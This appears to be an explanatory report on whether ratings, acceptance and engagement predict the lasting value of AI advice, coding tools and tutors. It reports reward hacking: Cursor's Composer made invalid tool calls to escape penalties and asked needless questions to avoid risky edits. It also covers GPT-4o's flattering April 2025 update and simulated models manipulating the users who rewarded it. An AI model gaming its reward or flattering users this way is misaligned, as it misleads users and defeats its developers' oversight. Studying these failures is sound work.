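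The result depends partly on the signs the model used to identify misled users. It treated expressions of regret as evidence of a misguided action, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which probably go with good ratings. The study is therefore good evidence that misled users can be delighted, but weaker evidence about how they rate conversations on average.

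The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a random guess would meet it at least half the time. An error of one level can also move a conversation from mild to moderate, across the cutoff Sharma and colleagues used.

Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may reflect only one useful reply among dozens. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer, and people who want reassurance may rate any answer highly. The researchers could see later regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so they missed most of it. Someone who gave a thumbs-up for a drafted message and lost a friend over it the next day would still appear satisfied.

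Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a standard preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between responses, has the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over the user's judgment, had Claude write up to 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select the one it scored highest. Giving the preference model more responses to choose from did not substantially change the share of selected responses that took over the user's judgment, so it neither favoured such responses, as the thumbs data might suggest, nor selected against them.

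### Experiments with flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how similar people react to different answers. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering version changed each average, in points on a seven-point scale.

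| | Imagined disputes, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined disputes, varying stated author (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

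In every experiment, people preferred the advice that made them less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. A developer choosing between the two versions by users' quality ratings or their intention to return would have picked the flattering one each time.

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote letters to the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of letters written after critical advice contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% after flattering advice. A letter is closer to real behaviour than an answer on a scale, but the recipient was imaginary. The researchers did not follow up with the live-chat participants to see whether they reconciled.

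The second experiment also showed that ratings can change without the advice's influence changing. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. Participants who were told a person wrote it rated the reply 0.64 points higher, but the label did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Users who rate an AI's advice lower may therefore be influenced by it just as much as users who rate it higher.

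These experiments compare flattery with criticism, which probably exaggerates how much flattery raises ratings. In the live chats, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint of the same work) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of being criticised. The live chats also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to be reluctant to apologise.

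### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant and a longer follow-up. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering version found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice.

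People who used the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.20). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the difference seems to lie in how they felt about that time. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their assistant, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family.

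This is some of the best evidence that highly rated support can leave people slightly worse off, but it is not conclusive. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The flattering and neutral groups did not clearly differ in general emotional wellbeing or on two of the study's primary outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, because flattery is most likely to do harm there. Its effect in everyday conversations may be smaller.

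Other experiments in the same paper suggest that more specific questions would help. After a single conversation, 391 people rated the kinds of support they had received. The flattering version scored higher than the neutral one for recognising their strengths (*d* = 0.73) and for emotional support (*d* = 0.54), but the two scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07).

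When another 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People can apparently separate comfort from useful advice when asked to, but a thumbs-up combines the two in a single rating.

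### Following advice and feeling better

Advice can hardly help if nobody follows it, so whether people follow it might be a better measure than their ratings. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this in a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while others had a casual conversation.

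Of those who received advice, 75% later said they had followed it. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and that the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversation.

A developer who counted followed advice as a success would have recorded three successes in every four conversations, even though users' wellbeing did not measurably improve. The three-in-four figure relies on people's own reports, and some of them probably planned to do what the AI suggested anyway.

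General wellbeing depends on so much else that even good advice from a single 20-minute conversation might not noticeably change it within two weeks, so the lack of an effect is not strong evidence that the advice was bad. It would be more informative to ask participants whether their particular problem had improved, and to compare their answers with those of people who had the same problem but got no advice.

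### Liking and wanting a companion

Another difficulty is that, with repeated use, people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with friendly AI. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. With it, they made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

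They then randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 UK adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was from 0 to 100.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. A test based on first conversations would have overstated the later advantage nearly threefold. Moderate warmth was the most popular setting, and the warmest version put some people off.

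Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster than that of people with the cold versions. Participants' sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

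Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. The results still show why ratings and return visits can differ. A thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, while retention is closer to a measure of wanting. In this trial, neither came with better health.

Friendliness alone did not affect ratings of helpfulness, which differed by only 0.2 points between the warm and cold versions. Asking whether a response was helpful may therefore prevent friendliness from inflating ratings, although flattery still inflated them in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

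Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics. The emotional conversations scored 4.3 points lower for helpfulness but 8.6 points higher for reliance, which covered acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Reliance was higher partly because a conversation about politics gives people less to act on. Still, a developer who tracked reliance would prefer the conversations that users found less helpful.

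Familiarity can change ratings too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. For some participants, the model used personal information from a survey or remembered earlier conversations. How competent, useful and close the model seemed changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. If one version of an assistant has mostly new users and another has mostly regular ones, their average ratings could differ even if the responses were equally good.

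### Heavy use and poor outcomes

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, describes a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers compared features such as text and voice, and measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Longer daily use went with worse outcomes, but the summary describes this link as a correlation, not a causal effect. The trial therefore does not establish that heavy chatbot use harms wellbeing, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

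Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. A breakup could increase both loneliness and use. Two of the outcomes, emotional dependence and problematic use, are also close to heavy use by definition, so we would expect them to correlate with it.

Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than other conversations but, at moderate levels of use, with less dependence and less problematic use. A single wellbeing score would hide these opposite results.

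Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the amount of use, because they decided how often people talked to the AI. Besides the daily group, 1,506 people recruited from the same pool had one conversation and completed a final survey a month later. But even the daily group talked for only five to ten minutes at a time, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who spends hours a day with an AI companion.

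Averages may also miss harm concentrated in a few people. In a separate analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, OpenAI found that emotional engagement was rare, and that even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group showed a lot of it. If that group fared badly, the average rating across all users would barely change.

### A chatbot whose users felt better

The correlation between use and wellbeing is reversed for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. All four measures of daily functioning improved, and people who used the app on more days had slightly better final scores, after adjustment for starting scores. The last two columns show how much of the remaining variation in final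 scores each measure of engagement accounts for.

| | Start | Week 4 | Gain (*d*) | Explained by days of use | Explained by messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 4.96 | 5.46 | 0.20 | 1.05% | 0.27% |
| Relationship satisfaction (1–9) | 4.50 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 1.15% | 0.14% |
| Sleep quality (0–10) | 4.38 | 5.02 | 0.26 | 1.11% | 0.19% |
| Days out of the house per week | 4.83 | 5.10 | 0.14 | 0.64% | 0.22% |

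Engagement and benefit could go together here. Regular practice helps with many skills, and patients in ordinary therapy tend to improve more with more sessions. Van Swearingen and colleagues say that purpose-built tools learn from rewards for better health and clinically appropriate responses, in addition to or instead of rewards for user satisfaction. If that training works, people might come back because the chatbot is helping them. The users also showed no increase in grandiosity, one of the harms critics expect from flattering chatbots, although the researchers measured it with a single question.

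Without a control group, however, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from Ash. People tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. The users' starting score for life satisfaction was well below the international average of 6.7 that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite. If people drawn from a population with that average happened to score 4.96 on one day, and scores four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.7, their expected score after four weeks without any help would be:

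6.7 − 0.7 × (6.7 − 4.96) ≈ 5.5

The Ash users reached 5.46. This calculation shows that a gain of this size can occur without any effect from Ash. Ash may still have had an effect, because many of its users had probably been unhappy for a long time and would have recovered less on their own.

The sample also leaves out people who stopped using the app, whether because it didn't help them or because they no longer needed it. Van Swearingen and colleagues included only users who completed a survey inside the app in week 4, and these users were more engaged than a random sample of Ash's users. The median participant spent about 39 hours on the app in four weeks, or roughly 84 minutes a day, although the app may have been open but idle for some of that time.

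Days of use were only weakly linked to life satisfaction, with ten more days on the app associated with an extra 0.27 points on the 0–10 scale. Causation could also run in either direction, since people who feel better may find it easier to keep up a routine, and people who don't benefit from the app may stop using it and stay unhappy.

Van Swearingen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that encouraging users to return regularly may do more good than encouraging long conversations. This design can't support that claim about cause and effect. The evidence for a difference between days and messages is also weaker than it looks. The number of messages had no significant link with any of the four measures, but its link with life satisfaction narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.061), and the researchers report no test of whether days had a stronger link than messages.

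The conclusion also suits a company that benefits when people keep using its app. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, a third received a stipend from the company for this research, and the fourth lists it among several sources of pay or funding. A more convincing study would make a random half of applicants wait four weeks for access, and send reminders to a random half of those who got it immediately. Independent researchers would then run a survey outside the app that covered every applicant, including those who had stopped using the app.

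## Do acceptance and satisfaction predict lasting value in coding and learning?

Developers who accept more of an AI tool's suggestions feel slightly more productive, but there is little evidence that their code lasts longer or is more useful. In learning, trials of AI tutors have found both gains and losses in later results, and students' ratings would probably not have shown which had occurred. Lasting value is still easier to test in coding and learning than in advice, because researchers can check the result without asking the user. They can use a project's records to see whether a line of code is still there months later, or give students an exam without AI to see what they can do alone.

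### From an accepted suggestion to code that stays

As a developer types, a coding tool suggests the next words or lines, which the developer can accept with one key. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Developers may delete or rewrite an accepted suggestion within minutes. If the code stays, it usually becomes part of a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the project's main code. The project may later publish the code in a release, the version people install, and someone then has to maintain it.

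Users delete or heavily rewrite many of the code suggestions they accept. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of a tool for automating IT systems accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. The rate falls to 49.1% when it excludes suggestions that users then deleted or changed by at least half. These made up about a quarter of the accepted suggestions.

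The main evidence in favour of acceptance rates comes from GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, emailed a survey to 17,420 early users and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Acceptance rate correlated with their average answer more strongly than any other single measure did, but the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The researchers also recorded whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged or nearly so, after periods of 30 seconds to ten minutes, and all of these persistence measures correlated less strongly with the survey answers.

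This doesn't mean that acceptance predicts lasting value better than persistence does. The outcome was how productive people felt. Accepting a suggestion is a quick judgment that it looks useful, so we would expect it to agree with the same person's later judgment that the tool is useful. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether code lasts. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring.

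### How acceptance can rise without more retained code

Making suggestions shorter and safer can raise their acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites research by Mozannar and colleagues that found the same problem. The paper adds that a rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding a developer of a function's name.

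Suppose one model shows 100 suggestions of 60 characters each. Developers accept 30 of them and keep 70% of the text, so 1,260 characters stay in the code. A second model shows 100 suggestions of 25 characters. Developers accept 45 and keep 90%, which leaves about 1,010 characters. The second model has a 50% higher acceptance rate but contributes 20% less code.

GitHub now also tracks accepted-and-retained characters, which would rank the first model higher. In the release that the post describes, both measures rose, retained characters by 20% and acceptance by 12%. Counting characters is also risky, because long code is not necessarily better. An early version of the model learned to write long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

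A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained its suggestion model to do this. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

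0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

GitHub has published similar figures for three releases of a Copilot feature that predicts a developer's next edit. The last column of the table shows the two changes multiplied together, which assumes that both are relative and that the tool had as many opportunities to make suggestions after each release as before it.

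| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by roughly a quarter while developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer. They may still have preferred the new versions, since bad suggestions are distracting and GitHub made the May change after complaints that there were too many. But the higher rate does not mean that the tools contributed more code. Only April's release, which had the smallest rise in acceptance rate, clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions.

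### Cursor's training on live reactions

Cursor has gone further with Composer, an AI agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains it on customers' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, converts customers' reactions into rewards, and trains the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the new version passes tests for serious regressions, customers start using it and the cycle begins again.

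Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed helps training because users' reactions to an old version are less informative about how the new one behaves, and training on them raises the risk of reinforcing a behavior past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Measuring whether edits stay improves on counting acceptances. However, Cursor is reporting on its own product, and its post omits the sample size, margin of error, baseline rate and how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. Users typically react within an hour of an edit, so the training signal probably covers hours rather than months. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

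Jackson and colleagues give more detail about what went wrong. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could not lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the model had no incentive to stop asking them, and the rate of edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

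The share of edits that last is also an incomplete measure, because an agent can raise it by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting hard tasks. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks are easy and 30 are hard, and that edits last 90% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones. An agent that attempts every task produces 78 lasting edits, a rate of 78%. An agent that edits only on the easy tasks and asks questions on the hard ones has a rate of 90% but produces 63 lasting edits. Counting lasting edits per request instead of per edit would reveal this loss.

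Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes this kind of gaming easier to catch, since people trying to get work done will notice and complain. That is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy people immediately, but less so for code that works today and is hard to change next year, because users have not yet run into the problem. Simulated users don't remove the risk either. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during training in simulated sessions, the next model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and the company added rewards to correct such habits.

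### Does AI-written code last after merging?

Code in public projects can be tracked for longer. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, comparing lines written by AI agents with lines written by people in the same project. At any given time, developers modified surviving agent lines at a 17% lower rate than surviving human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). This contradicts the common worry that agents write disposable code.

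*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that agent code outlasts human code only when each pull request counts equally, whatever its length. The advantage comes entirely from agents that work under a person's supervision, mainly Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code from Devin, a more autonomous agent, lasted about as long as human code overall, but developers changed 12.0% of its lines within two weeks of merging, compared with 9.6% of human lines and 8.3% of lines from supervised agents.

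The comparison also depends on whether it includes code that a project has copied from elsewhere or generated automatically. Such files held 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When they were included, developers modified 50.3% of the human lines rather than 30.1%, which would have made the agents look much better by comparison. Agent code did not change sooner than human code from the same project in any of the study's designs, so that finding is more reliable.

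Even a reliable measure of survival is only loosely related to quality. Developers often rewrite good code because the product is growing, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or dares to touch it. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would modify agent code than the code's content was. Survival therefore depends heavily on where a line is in the project. The study also covers only merged code, so it leaves out whatever reviewers rejected.

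### More pull requests, fewer extra releases

Companies that want to know whether AI helps their developers often use the amount of output as a proxy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

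The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of the rise was common to all developers, whether or not they used AI. After comparing developers with others in the same month, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. They found little sign that developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

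How much developers used the tools predicted their extra output fairly well. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, average users produced 5% to 26% more, and light users produced no more. But productive developers also have more occasions to use AI, so the causation may run both ways.

Quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or dropped slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. But the total number of pull requests had doubled, so a flat share still meant more reversals. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing it, and human review had declined. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer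 fell from 39% to 21%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, from early drafts to published software. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

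| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at each step towards software that customers can use. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers now write roughly 13 times as many lines for each release, and the average release is unlikely to have become 13 times better. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because AI speeds up the writing but people still have to review the changes, decide what to build and prepare each release.

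Demirer and colleagues also looked for an effect on the people who use software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may take time to find users. The study can't separate these explanations because its only evidence about quality is how many people rate or download an app.

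A line count would therefore have exaggerated the gain in releases, and more so with better tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the developer raised lines by 741% and releases by 20%.

### Complexity and the feeling of speed

Some costs of AI-written code appear only when someone has to change it. *Speed at the cost of quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Projects using Cursor sped up at first, but the gain faded while the increase in code complexity persisted. Complex code tends to slow later work, so a team that judged Cursor by its first month would have been too optimistic.

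Complexity is a warning sign rather than proof of harm. In a controlled experiment that He and colleagues cite, developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and the researchers found no loss of maintainability. Both results could hold if AI does little harm to small, well-defined programs but tends to make large projects more complex.

Developers may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers do tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A satisfaction survey would therefore have suggested that AI saved time.

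The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*, a blog post, reports that METR regards the slowdown figure as one point on a trend, not a constant. In February 2026, METR said its attempt to repeat the trial was probably biased because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the study. METR thought the tools had likely become more helpful, but it could not measure by how much. The developers' reluctance shows strong attachment to the tools, but attachment alone can't show that the tools save time, since people in the first trial valued them while working more slowly with them.

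### Practice with AI and exams without it

Students can misjudge AI in much the same way, because an assistant can improve their work without teaching them anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a trial with nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. Some practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third group with only their books and notes.

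Students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the group without AI on practice problems, but 17% lower on an exam taken without AI. Students using the tutor version scored 127% higher on practice problems and about the same on the exam. Judging by practice scores, a school would correctly rank the tutor above the ordinary chatbot but wrongly rank both above having no AI, which is the more important comparison for the school.

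A well-designed AI tutor can do better. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Students took tests modelled on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, before and after the session. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by about 7 percentage points in maths and 5 in verbal reasoning, and its overall gains were statistically equivalent to those from human tutors. The second test came straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how much students remembered later.

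Northcutt and colleagues also tested an engagement signal, the number of messages each student sent. In maths, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and students who solved more had larger gains. Neither link was statistically significant in verbal reasoning, where students sent fewer but longer messages. The signal was therefore informative in only one subject, even within one product and one hour. Even in maths, sending more messages may not have caused the better results, because students who follow the lesson well may find it easier to keep talking.

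*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a year-long study in Arizona in which teachers gave 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, an AI maths tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who solved fewer or none. The same caution applies here, because the students who practised more may have been more motivated and would have done better anyway.

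### A loss in Maryland and gains elsewhere

Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who led the Arizona study, also ran a randomized trial with a very different result, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025, to add an AI tutor to their course website or to teach as usual. Among classes in the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. At that difference, a random student from a class with the tutor would have a higher grade than a random student from a class without it about 40% of the time. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

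Participation on the course website, including submitting assignments, taking quizzes and joining discussions, fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations. Of the students' requests to the tutor, 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, only 11% were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

It is tempting to conclude that students handed their thinking over to the tutor and learned less. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor had affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of:

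0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would take an average student to about the bottom 3%, which is not believable as the effect of a chatbot that many students opened only once. The tutor may have changed how instructors taught or how other students behaved. The result may also be due to chance, because the trial randomized only 30 instructors and one group may have included more strict graders. Final grades also include coursework, so they do not measure only what students can do without AI. The trial supports the claim that adding a tutor does not guarantee a benefit more strongly than the claim that using one does harm.

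Two other trials found gains of a similar size to Maryland's loss. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared classes whose instructors had built their own AI tools with classes that had none. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations.

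One explanation is that instructors or teachers organised the use of AI in both of these trials, whereas in Maryland most students could ignore it and did. At the end of term, only two Maryland instructors had the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one. But the trials also differ in country, age group, subject and type of test, so this explanation remains a guess.

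### Could students' ratings have told these trials apart?

In Maryland, at most 15% of the students with access could have rated the tutor, and they were probably the ones who liked it enough to return. Usage logs would have been more informative because they showed that most students never opened the tutor, a good reason to doubt that it was helping. But the logs could not show whether grades would stay the same or fall.

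Ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. The 19-university trial surveyed only students in the AI classes, so it can't show whether they were more satisfied than students in the other classes. *An AI tutor enters academia*, a study by the German research institute bidt, compared users and non-users of a university tutor called OneTutor. Users said that it helped them learn, yet frequent users, occasional users and non-users felt that they had learned about equally well. Students chose whether to use OneTutor, so the study can't show what it added to their learning. It does show that students who say a tutor helped them aren't necessarily saying that they learned more than they would have without it.

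Students may not know how much they have learned. In the Turkish trial, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Experts' opinions were not a reliable guide to learning either. When Northcutt and colleagues asked 51 expert tutors to compare AI-written lesson plans and practice problems, some low-ranked models still produced learning gains equivalent to those from human tutors.

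Satisfaction does sometimes track learning. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomized trial in which AI-assisted teaching could undermine learning, and students found the classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. In that trial the teachers used the AI, and students could recognise at once that their lessons were duller. The Turkish students got help that made their own work easier, and the harm to their learning stayed hidden until the exam. Ratings may be more trustworthy when AI makes learning less pleasant than when it makes learning easier, although two trials are too few to establish that.

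## What happens when an AI system is trained on the signal?

Training an assistant on users' reactions usually improves those reactions but can also make the answers worse. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o that users preferred and returned to more often, then withdrew it within days of release because it flattered them. In simulations, models trained on feedback have learned to manipulate the few users who reward manipulation while behaving well with everyone else. OpenAI has since trained its models against sycophancy and reports large improvements on its own measurements, but there is less independent evidence, and it is less encouraging.

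### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

To build the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good responses, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that score well on several signals. These signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

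For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before that. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of daily comparisons in which ChatGPT users chose the better of two responses. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The training may therefore have made the model's answers more likeable without making the model much more capable. Some employees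 warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the April version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy.

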